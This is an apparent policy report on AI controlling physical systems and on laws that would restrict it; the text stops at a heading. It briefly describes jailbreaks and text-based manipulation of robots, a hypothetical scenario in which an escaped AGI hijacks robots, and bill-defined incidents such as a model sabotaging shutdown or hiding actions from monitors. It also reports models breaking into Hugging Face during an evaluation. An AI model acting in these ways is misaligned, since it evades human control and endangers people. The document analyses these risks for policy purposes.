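- **Every five minutes or so in many markets**, dispatch software works out the cheapest mix of power stations that can meet demand without overloading a line, and sends each one its target output.

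Protective relays work separately and disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Engineers wrote the rules or equations that all of these systems follow, so by the engineering test they use automatic control without AI.

Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an operator expects demand of 10,000 megawatts and a learned model predicts 2,000 megawatts of wind power. The dispatch software orders the other 8,000 from gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations. If the wind delivers only 1,700, the grid is 300 megawatts short and reserve plants must fill the gap.

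Forecasts like this are hard to classify. A control-room engineer can overrule them, but in a five-minute cycle most go straight into the dispatch calculation. The learned model sends no commands to power stations, but unlike a maintenance forecast, it affects the signals that control their output. Exempting all forecasting would leave this influence unregulated, but a rule covering every forecast that feeds an automatic system could apply even to the weather service.

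Learned software gets closer to direct control in grid batteries. Tesla's Autobidder combines machine learning with conventional optimisation to predict electricity prices, offer a battery's capacity to the market and manage when the battery charges and discharges. A separate battery management system monitors voltage and temperature and can disconnect the cells. If the trading software stops, the battery can usually sit idle safely, though the grid loses the power or reserve the battery was supplying.

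Mistakes are more dangerous in switching, which means opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute power. Many local networks already isolate a damaged section and restore power to the rest automatically, usually by following written logic. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run competitions in which learned agents reroute power on a simulated grid. No transmission operator appears to have announced that a learned model switches its real lines without human approval, which fits CISA's description of industry generally.

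### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it by injection or pump. In an automated insulin-dosing system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm uses the readings to calculate the dose, and a pump delivers it. Most are called "hybrid" because the user still has to enter meals.

Tandem's Control-IQ shows how the loop works. The sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and the algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it responds to the prediction as follows:

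| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Pump's response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops the background flow of insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces the flow |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the user's programmed flow |
| Above 160 | Increases the flow |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The pump deliberately gives less than a full correction. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the predicted level is 210 and the target is 110. A full correction would be 100 divided by 50, or 2 units. The pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units, before accounting for insulin still active from earlier doses.

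This caution makes sense because the pump can't remove insulin it has delivered. A dose keeps working for hours, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death. The algorithm can counter an excess only by stopping the flow, and the user may still have to eat sugar. But the flow can't safely stay off for long, because several hours without insulin can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. So if sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to the user's preset flow. If the pump fails, the user has to inject insulin.

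Control-IQ changes doses without anyone's approval, so it is closed-loop control, but engineers chose its thresholds and equations. Some competing systems adapt to the user. Insulet's Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of a person's daily insulin needs from recent use, while Beta Bionics' iLet starts from body weight and then adjusts. These systems only adjust numbers within a structure that engineers designed, which is a much more limited kind of learning than training a neural network to choose the dose. Whether this makes them AI in law could depend on how the law defines the term. Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a neural network in a small trial, after training it to imitate a conventional controller.

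Manufacturers' customer figures suggest that at least several hundred thousand people use automated dosing, though the figures can include people who own a suitable pump but run it manually. They also don't show how many people use a learned controller, so a law on "AI that doses medicine" might apply to nearly all of these people or hardly any.

### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-based medical devices. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,614 entries in September 2026, none of which uses generative AI. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiovascular devices for another 154. Most entries therefore analyse scans and other images and do not control physical equipment.

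A few radiology devices come closer to controlling physical equipment. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) includes radiation therapy planning among the types of radiology device. Planning software helps decide where a treatment machine will aim its beam, though clinicians approve the plan first.

The list is a poor guide to insulin dosing. The FDA regulates insulin-dosing controllers as clinical chemistry devices, a category outside the six largest that Mesko reports. Those six account for 1,539 entries, which leaves at most 75 for all other specialties, including clinical chemistry. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the list is not comprehensive and that the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries. A pump that uses AI could therefore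 be missing if its summary mentioned only a "predictive algorithm".

Lee and Youn counted 1,430 FDA authorisations up to the end of 2025, but the number of distinct products is smaller because they counted updated versions of the same device separately whenever the FDA had authorised them separately. They also warn that "authorization is not adoption", since an authorised device might be in thousands of hospitals or in none.

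Growth in the total can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported about 1,450 devices in June, 164 fewer than Mesko found three months later. The FDA adds entries in batches, so the difference partly reflects when it updated the list.

### The missing census of fixed systems

There is no official list, even an imperfect one, of the plants, buildings and grids where a learned model changes set points or commands actuators, and no one appears to have published a count. An inspector looking at the Yokkaichi column could miss the AI, because it works through the valves and control system that were already there.

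Imubit, a US company that sells learned controllers to refineries and other plants, claims over 90 closed-loop applications and says that 7 of the 10 largest US refiners trust its products. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) already gave the number of applications as "more than 90" in September 2024. These figures are good evidence that learned control in refineries goes well beyond a few Japanese trials. They are less useful for measuring growth, because Imubit's page is undated. An "application" might cover one processing unit or several, and the total doesn't show how many are in use at any given time.

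Firms also publicise launches and good results far more readily than withdrawals. A count based on press releases would miss both the failures and the plants whose operators never announced anything.

Surveys also don't reliably show how many plants use AI to control equipment. Yokogawa questioned 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturers in 2021, and 42% expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. That figure doesn't show what their plants were running at the time. A survey question about whether a plant "uses AI" would group plants where a learned model controls valves with those that use AI only for maintenance forecasts or office chatbots.

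A census would also have to decide what to count. The Kawasaki refinery could be counted as one site, two processing units or at least 13 valves. Processing units are probably the best choice for a regulator, because a processing unit is roughly what an operator would have to hand back to people or older software if it had to remove the AI. Only the owners could supply such a count, and they would have to report what the fallback is and when staff last used it.

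## General-purpose AI models connected to machines

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki each run one industrial process. A general-purpose model can write letters and also operate equipment, once someone gives it a way to send commands. It may use ordinary device commands, such as "unlock" or "heat to 21 °C". If its developers have trained it on recordings of robots, it may instead turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

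### Calling device commands

Developers call each command that a model may use a tool. Suppose someone comes home on a winter evening and says, "Unlock the front door and warm the house up." An assistant built on a language model would handle the request roughly like this:

1. Software turns the speech into text and sends it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes two commands in a fixed format. One names the front-door lock and the action "unlock", and the other names the thermostat and a target of 21 °C.
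3. Conventional software checks that both devices exist and that the owner allows these commands, then forwards them.
4. The lock's motor draws back the bolt, and the thermostat starts working towards its new set point.
5. Each device reports its state, and the model turns the reports into a spoken reply.

In Amazon's instructions for lock makers, the unlock command has no settings, so the model chooses only which lock to open and whether to open it. The lock then reports that it is locked, unlocked or jammed. The model has more discretion over the heating, because the person never mentioned a temperature and the model had to pick 21 °C. But it only changes the set point, and the thermostat's own control loop still runs the boiler.

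Named commands are easy to screen. A few lines of conventional code could block every "unlock" command between midnight and 6 a.m., regardless of why the model sent it, but couldn't be used to determine whether a person at the door at noon was a burglar.

Longer requests need several commands in a row, and each command adds another chance of error. A hypothetical model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete six steps without a mistake only about 74% of the time.

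### Turning images into movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Perlo and colleagues say such models treat control as next-token prediction, the method chatbots use to produce text piece by piece.

Suppose a robot arm is told to "put the cup in the sink" and can move its gripper up to 5 cm forwards or backwards in one step (the figures are invented). The designers divide this 10 cm range into 256 slots, numbered from 0, each slightly under 0.4 mm wide. A move of 2 cm forwards ends 7 cm from the backward end of the range, in slot 179. The model receives an image of the cup and predicts "179", much as it would predict the next word of a sentence. It predicts similar numbers for the other directions, the angle of the wrist and the opening of the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the model predicts again.

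Some newer models, such as π0.5 from the US company Physical Intelligence, generate a short sequence of movements all at once. In π0.5, a separate component does this by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in stages until they form a usable path. If a hand appears in front of the arm while it follows that path, the arm may not react until the next sequence, unless a separate sensor stops it.

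A filter has little information to work with in either design. The command "Lower the gripper by 2 cm" is harmless over an empty table but dangerous over someone's fingers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, argue that existing AI safety methods rely on language and are poorly suited to checking actuator commands. They also point out that driverless cars can aim to avoid contact, but a robot that washes dishes has to touch things.

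These models are less general than chatbots. According to Alt and colleagues, they still need adapting to each robot and task, and they perform worse with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. π0.5 did well in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, but it needed a broad mix of data, 97.6% of which came from sources such as other robots, web images and hand-written labels for the steps of a task.

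Developers can also combine the two arrangements. A language model chooses the next step in words, such as "pick up the cup", and a vision-language-action model carries it out. A filter can screen the steps, but not the movements used to carry them out.

### Home assistants

Home assistants are the largest deployed case, and they are products rather than trials. Amazon announced Alexa+, which connects language models to its Alexa speakers, in early 2025. In January 2026, the company said it had sold more than 600 million devices, 97% of which could support the new assistant, according to Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026). By late October, Amazon (2026) claimed "hundreds of millions" of customers for "the new Alexa experiences".

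That figure includes people who ask for songs and recipes as well as those who open doors. Even so, if 1% of 200 million customers had connected a lock (both numbers are hypothetical), language models could operate the locks on two million front doors.

Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, entered early access in October 2025 and has replaced Google Assistant on the company's own speakers, cameras, doorbells and displays. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that it is available in 19 countries. Akella (2026), in *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home*, writes that Google's home software gives access to hundreds of millions of devices, though Gemini may never have sent a command to most of them.

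Human checks vary with the device and the request. Alexa can't unlock a door until the owner turns on that feature in the app. Consumer Reports found that when Amazon introduced the feature, users also had to speak a PIN each time they unlocked a door, and three wrong attempts disabled the feature. A PIN mainly keeps out strangers, but it also gives the owner a chance to stop a mistake, since an assistant that misheard "lock" as "unlock" would have to ask for the PIN first.

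Lights and heating need less protection, and the assistant can act on hints. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* gives the example of a person saying "It's dark in this room" and Alexa adjusting the lights. The person has not approved any particular action and may not have meant to ask for one, but they can usually reverse the change.

Google has gone further by removing the need for a spoken request. A user can describe an event in ordinary language, such as a package arriving, and choose a routine to run when Gemini recognises it on camera. The user approves the routine once, perhaps months in advance, and nobody confirms that the event happened before the devices respond. The lack of confirmation hardly matters if the routine turns on a porch light, but it would matter more if the routine opened a garage.

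The companies acknowledge that these systems make mistakes. When Amazon launched Alexa+, it wrote that language models can be unpredictable and often answer the same question differently. It considered this tolerable in some conversations but not in controlling a home. Amazon built extra systems to tie the model's answers to reliable information, but its announcement gave no error rate.

Google has had trouble with commands that affected too many devices. Shrivastava (2026), in *Google releases update for its Home app, improves Gemini-powered commands*, describes a fix that limited "turn off all lights" to the current home for users with more than one home. Another fix limited "turn off the kitchen" to the kitchen's lights. A permission check would not have caught either problem, because the user was allowed to switch off all the devices affected.

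### Robots that run on commercial models

Robots that run on vision-language-action models are at an earlier stage. Perlo and colleagues cite robots that unpacked groceries with little prior context, but they observe that companies are only slowly pairing new models with hardware good enough to use them. A filmed demonstration shows that a robot managed a task at least once, but not how many attempts it took or whether the robot could do it in a different kitchen.

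A few companies have started selling to consumers. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, opened orders for its household humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, priced at $20,000. If the owner agreed, 1X staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. Remote operation is a strong human check while it lasts, but it lets a stranger see and handle things in the customer's home.

There is no public count of robots that run on such models, and humanoid sales are a poor substitute.

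### Laboratories

Chemists and biologists have connected language models to automated laboratories, mostly as research projects. In 2023 a group at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 searched for information, wrote code for laboratory instruments and carried out well-known chemical reactions. People still moved the sample plates between instruments but left the experimental decisions to the software.

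OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments on producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The companies say the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. Software checked each design before the laboratory ran it, and people handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

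This is slow closed-loop control. Each loop takes hours or days instead of milliseconds, so a person could review every batch without delaying the work much. A laboratory that skips the review does so mainly to save labour rather than time.

### The Mars rover

JPL calls the Perseverance drives planned with Claude a demonstration. Claude worked more like a home assistant than a vision-language-action model, because it wrote ordinary commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL's engineers already used.

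Anthropic says the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised the draft and revised it. The engineers estimate that this method will halve their planning time, but that estimate is based on only two drives.

The simulation and corrections gave this case the most thorough human review of any described here. The rover was also slow, taking two and a half hours for the second drive at about 1.6 metres a minute. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that mission staff use after a drive, when they can no longer change the route, to see why the onboard software chose one path over another.

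Few people would accept a review like JPL's for their door lock. It made sense for the rover because nobody can repair it, and because planning by hand was slow enough that checking the model's work could still save time.

### Experiments on reliability and refusal

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. In the experiment, called Butter-Bench, the robot had to find butter and deliver it to a person. The researchers gave the models simple commands for moving and taking pictures, and split the job into parts such as finding the package, planning a route and waiting until the person had taken the butter. The best model succeeded in 40% of trials on average, while people operating the robot with the same tools averaged 95%.

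The models were worst at planning movements in several stages and understanding what the people around them needed. Extra training in reasoning about physical space didn't raise the score. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 40% is out of date. The experiment is still useful. The robot's wheels and low-level software worked well enough for people to do the job, so most of the gap came from the models' decisions.

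IS-Bench, also from 2025, tested whether models notice hazards during household chores. It used 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 hazards and checked whether the model dealt with each hazard at the right moment. This is stricter than checking only the final state of the room, because a robot that turns off the stove after a towel has caught fire still ends with the stove off. Alt and colleagues report that instructing models to reason about safety first made them safer but considerably worse at completing the chores. A company that sells household robots would therefore have a commercial reason to weaken the instruction.

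Refusing a harmful order is a separate problem from noticing a hazard. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a robot that runs on a chatbot has the same training and the same weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers bypassed those refusals on commercially available robots. Alt and colleagues report other trials in which printed text on posters and bags misled robots that read it through their cameras. In such a case, the owner may have done nothing wrong, because the text came from the surroundings.

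These results add to the case for protections that work independently of the model. A pressure sensor on the gripper works the same way whether the model misinterpreted an order, followed a malicious one or read a misleading sign.

### Connections that nobody reports

A language model that operates a lock is even harder to spot than the AI at Yokkaichi, because it usually runs in a distant data centre. Most Alexa devices already in people's homes could support Alexa+, so Amazon could bring a language model into those homes without replacing the devices.

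A model's developer can't easily count such connections either. Home Assistant is a popular program that people run on their own computers to manage their homes. Its setup guide *Anthropic* tells users to obtain an API key (a code that lets one program use another company's service), paste it into the settings and choose which devices Claude may control. None of these steps requires users to tell Anthropic that the key will operate a heater. The guide for OpenAI's models is similar.

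Developers can sometimes see that their model is connected to a machine. The model needs to know what it can operate, so a request may include a label such as "front door lock", which the developer could search for. But searching for labels would mean monitoring customers' private requests, and the labels can mislead. A programmer testing an imaginary house sends the same text as someone with a real one. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*, users can also turn their own scripts into tools for the model. Depending on what the user wrote, a tool called "bedtime" might dim a lamp, or it might shut down the heating and lock every door.

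Some users run a model on their own computer, so no request leaves the building. Robots may also run models locally because, as Alt and colleagues point out, part of a robot's AI has to run in fast control loops, which leaves little time for messages to travel to a data centre and back. A developer can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model, but not to a copy the customer already has.

Large platforms can count connections more easily. Amazon has to know which locks a customer has linked, or Alexa couldn't operate them. But the number of possible connections is growing quickly because they are becoming easier to make. Amazon offers manufacturers a toolkit that reads a device's documentation and generates most of the connection to Alexa+ in hours. Digital Trends lists Bosch, Whirlpool and the lock maker Yale Home among the supported brands.

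It can also be unclear which model is in control. At launch, Alexa+ sent each request to the best-suited model from a group that included Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, so two requests from the same household might go to models from different companies. A regulator investigating a door that opened by mistake would need Amazon's records to find out which model was involved.

General-purpose models make it hard to decide whom a rule should bind. The model that planned the rover's route also drafts emails and analyses company accounts, so a rule that treated every model capable of operating a machine as a physical controller would cover nearly all general-purpose AI. Proposals to keep such models out of robots raise the same problem, because any customer with a robot and an API key could connect the two. A rule that covered only the connection between model and machine would be narrower,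 but it would have to bind whoever made the connection, who may be a hobbyist automating a radiator valve.

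## Laws and proposals that restrict AI control of physical systems

Lawmakers and researchers have not agreed on how to define which AI-controlled machines a rule should cover. Some proposals base this on the kind of AI, and others on where it operates, how dangerous the product is, or how much computing power was used to train the model. Weapons are debated separately. Few of the texts mention existing systems, so whether a rule covers a machine already in use usually depends on which of these criteria it applies.

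The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Trigger | Measure | Status | Who it binds | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Ban on artificial general intelligence in robot controllers | Research proposal, 2025 | Not specified | No clause |
| Place of use | Ban on AI in critical infrastructure | Opinion article | Presumably operators | No clause |
| Place of use | California's SB 833 | Stopped in committee, August 2026 | State agencies | An early version spared some |
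| Place of use | Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since April 2025 | Whoever uses the AI at a critical facility | No clause |
| Product risk | High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | Law, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Mainly providers, with some duties for users | Mostly spared until their design changes |
| Power of the model | AI Kill Switch Act | In a US House committee at last report | Large commercial developers | No clause |
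| Power of the model | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before the US Congress | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
| Weapons | UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty | Governments that join | Depends on the definition |

### A ban on artificial general intelligence in robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, describes two possible bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The first would keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. These machines would instead run narrow AI specialised for navigation and the task at hand, which an AGI could help design. The second would stop an AGI from building or downloading a robot controller unless a person directly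 authorised and supervised the work.

The second ban closes a gap in the first. Without it, an AGI in a data centre could write and install a new controller for a warehouse robot, and the robot itself would never contain any AGI. The same problem arises when a model rewrites a heating formula and the formula then operates the valve.

AGI is also different from the general-purpose models that people already connect to machines. Vermeer and colleagues treat it as a technology that might arrive and note that experts disagree about when. A household robot that takes instructions from a commercial language model would therefore be legal under their first ban until somebody decided that the model was an AGI.

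The main risk the paper describes is that an attacker could hijack many robots at once. It contrasts a hacked humanoid with a hacked specialised robot, such as a Roomba, which can do only limited damage. An AGI might find a flaw that many robots share, then give them orders they could carry out intelligently without further help. In the paper's most detailed scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block emergency crews' routes. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. The attacker could be a hostile state or an AGI that had escaped its developers' control.

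The scenario shows what such an attack could do, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is. The scenario also shows a limit of the first ban, because driverless vehicles with narrow AI could block a road just as well if the attacker could break into them. The paper acknowledges that a ban alone wouldn't be enough and lists other measures, including restrictions on wireless connections and compulsory shutdown modes.

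The researchers also have doubts about the two bans, which they present as examples that need more work. Mobility and skilled hands make a robot useful as well as dangerous, so a restriction that reduces the danger usually has an economic cost, and a ban would need broad agreement that it was worth that cost. Inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots, malicious builders would ignore the rule, and honest companies might design products that satisfied its wording but defeated its purpose. The researchers are firmer about weapons and would forbid the production and sale of armed, generally capable AGI robots for any civilian use.

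The definition may be the hardest part to fix. No test can cover "any intellectual task", and a company could defend its robot by pointing to one task the model fails. A regulator could instead choose a cutoff score on a set of tests, but developers would then have a reason to stop just below it.

The proposal has no clause on robots already in use. The researchers want rules soon, while designs are still easy to change. If no current robot contains AGI, a ban would not force any owner to switch one off, but it would limit the updates the robot could later receive. That limit may be the ban's most important effect, since the researchers warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Inspectors who checked robots only at the point of sale would miss such an update.

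### Calls to keep AI out of critical infrastructure

A rule based on where an AI is used doesn't need to define AGI. It can cover any AI that controls a power station or a waterworks, however capable it is.

In CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety*, Jennifer Sensiba argues for an outright ban on AI in power stations, gas lines and water treatment plants. She says governments can watch AI companies today because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. But computers keep shrinking, and someone may eventually be able to build a dangerous AI in a basement. The ban would protect these facilities no matter who had built the AI. Sensiba borrows this idea from emergency management, in which a disaster happens only when a hazard reaches people or property it can harm.

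She expects enforcement to be fairly easy because officials already inspect most of these sites. That seems optimistic, since an inspector could easily miss a controller like the one at Yokkaichi.

The proposal is also unclear about how much AI it would remove. Sensiba calls for a ban on the "use" of AI in critical infrastructure, then says AI shouldn't "control" these facilities. A ban on control would cover a learned model that adjusts valves, while a ban on use would also cover models that forecast wind power or warn staff that a pump is wearing out. Removing those models could make a site less safe. The article doesn't propose a transition period for plants that already depend on AI.

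### California's SB 833

CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) gives the history of a California bill that initially declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. Later versions replaced the prohibition with human oversight.

The last version of the bill covered any AI that state agencies used to operate, manage or control access to critical infrastructure. By 1 July 2026, agencies would have had to have people monitor each system in real time and approve each plan or action before the system carried it out. Agencies would also have had to train the responsible staff and assess each system every year.

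The bill defined critical infrastructure very broadly, including dams, farming, hospitals and chemical plants, but its duties applied only to state agencies. A private refinery could have let a learned controller run its crude unit without this oversight.

Requiring approval before every action would be impractical for many systems agencies use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 833* (2025), gives the example of AI that adjusts traffic signals on trial routes using live traffic data. If such a system controlled 50 junctions and changed the timing at each one every two minutes (invented figures), somebody would have to approve 1,500 changes an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, and would soon be approving them without reading them.

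The bill had an exception for this problem. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, the agency would have to review the system's actions periodically instead. That is sensible for traffic lights, but it let the agency that wanted to use the AI decide whether the exception applied. Most fast control loops would probably have qualified, so the prior approval requirement would have applied mainly to slow decisions.

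An earlier version exempted an existing automated decision system that was critical to state infrastructure if human oversight would cause an immediate pause and destabilise it. The author later replaced this with the exception for disruptive approvals, which covered both new and existing systems. The change meant that two agencies running identical software would not have different duties just because one had installed it sooner.

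California might have had trouble finding these systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a survey in which all 198 state bodies that replied said they used no high-risk automated decision systems. The committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in state infrastructure. One reason may be that the survey asked about decisions with legal or similar effects on people, such as access to housing or credit, so a traffic signal wouldn't have counted.

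The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0. Industry groups opposed it mainly because it also required reports of AI incidents, and its author removed that requirement in July 2025. But an Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, before it reached a final vote. This probably ended its chances, because the two-year legislative session closed at the end of that month.

### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

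Montana did pass a law, after removing its strongest safeguard. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have applied wherever an AI system controlled a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". The deployer, meaning the organisation using the AI, would have had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time
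- consider what a full shutdown might disrupt before carrying one out
- keep a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, review them every year and test them.

The last duty, a yearly test, was the most demanding. It would have shown whether the staff could still run the process by hand, which is the main uncertainty at a site like Yokkaichi.

The Montana Legislature deleted all three duties before it passed the bill. The enacted version requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk-management policy after it deploys the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the section now in force, also accepts a plan the deployer prepared under federal requirements. The Act has no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one.

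The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), the Act covers 22 categories of facility, including power plants, water systems and large factories. But the duty now applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The Act doesn't define "consequential decision", and it excludes AI intended for a narrow procedural task. A company whose learned controller adjusts two steam valves might argue that this exclusion applies, even if a mistake could damage the plant.

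The Act has no clause on existing systems. It took effect immediately and applies "when" critical AI controls a facility, so it seems to cover AI that was already running in April 2025. This puts little burden on owners, who must write a policy document but don't have to change their equipment. The deleted duties would have been much harder to meet at an existing plant designed without a way to return to manual control.

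The rest of the Act makes future restrictions more difficult. Montana may restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. In the introduced version, the examples of such an interest included ensuring that people could shut down the AI at a critical facility and take back control. The enacted version replaced that example with ensuring that the facility has a risk-management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so the state could still try to require a shutdown switch, but it would have to defend the rule in court without the original example to rely on.

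### The EU's product rules

The EU's AI Act has no general rule on physical control. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A controller can be high-risk mainly as a safety component, either of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an independent check under other EU laws, or in the running of road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

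For critical infrastructure, the Act's explanatory recitals describe a "safety component" narrowly, as something that protects people or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One of their examples is a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, a model that monitors for dangerous pressure could be high-risk, while a model that runs the pumps might not be, because the waterworks can't operate without it. A regulator would probably resist that result, and a company could avoid a dispute over the classification by keeping its safety functions in separate, conventional equipment.

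*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises the duties for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after the sale. A person must be able to understand the system well enough to supervise it, and to override or stop it where appropriate. This is less strict than the approval that SB 833 would have required before each action, so a fast control loop can comply.

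None of these duties applies yet. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several of them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

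The EU AI Act doesn't apply its high-risk duties directly to road vehicles, including driverless taxis. It leaves in place separate vehicle-safety laws, under which an authority must approve each new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. The Commission must take the high-risk duties into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery towards the same treatment. Under the original Act, an AI safety component in a factory robot could be subject to both the high-risk duties and the EU's separate machinery regulation. Manufacturers complained that they had to prove the same things twice. The amendment stops the duties from applying directly to machinery and allows the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. This removes some duplication, but how well it protects workers will depend on what the Commission writes.

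### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills in the US Congress would regulate powerful AI models. They don't mention robots or power stations as such, and would affect a machine only if it depended on one of these models.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* gives its number as H.R. 9917 and showed it in committee in late August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

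1. It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices.
2. It offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so the figures could change. The current figures would cover the largest commercial language models, but a single-purpose controller like the one at Yokkaichi would almost certainly fall far below them.

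Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down completely. The department could order these steps after a "covered incident" outside testing. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. They also include a model pursuing a goal nobody intended, for instance by disobeying its operator at a critical infrastructure site. This last kind requires no minimum amount of harm, so a covered model that ignored one instruction at a waterworks might qualify, although the department's response would have to be proportionate.

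Anadolu Agency observes that the incident that prompted the bill might not have triggered its emergency powers. Those powers generally exclude structured testing, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation.

The response could start with something less than a full shutdown. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring a range of measures that match the danger, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the department only has to consider these measures, it could decide not to require a backup, which would matter most to a machine's owner. The emergency powers are more abrupt, and the actions they specifically mention are stopping the model, cutting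 off users, suspending accounts and shutting down.

Suppose a warehouse's robots take their instructions from a covered model, and the developer receives a shutdown order. The developer must tell affected users as soon as practicable, which could be after the robots have stopped. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. If both sides use all their time, the warehouse is without the model for a week before the request is decided. A court challenge could take much longer. The developer would be unlikely to keep the model running for the warehouse, because defying the order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

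A shutdown would affect other machines less. If Alexa+ lost its language models, people could still open their doors with a key, and their thermostats would probably hold the last set point. A laboratory could postpone its next batch of experiments. A robot holding something heavy would need a conventional controller to put the load down safely, and the bill does not require the robot's owner to provide one.

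The bill has no cut-off date and no exemption for models already in use, so it would cover a model released in 2025 that met the cost and revenue conditions. But an order couldn't reach copies that customers run themselves, so it might stop the newest robots while older ones with local models kept working. When the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how companies distribute their models, which might let it deal with some of these cases.

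### The Sanders-Casar bill

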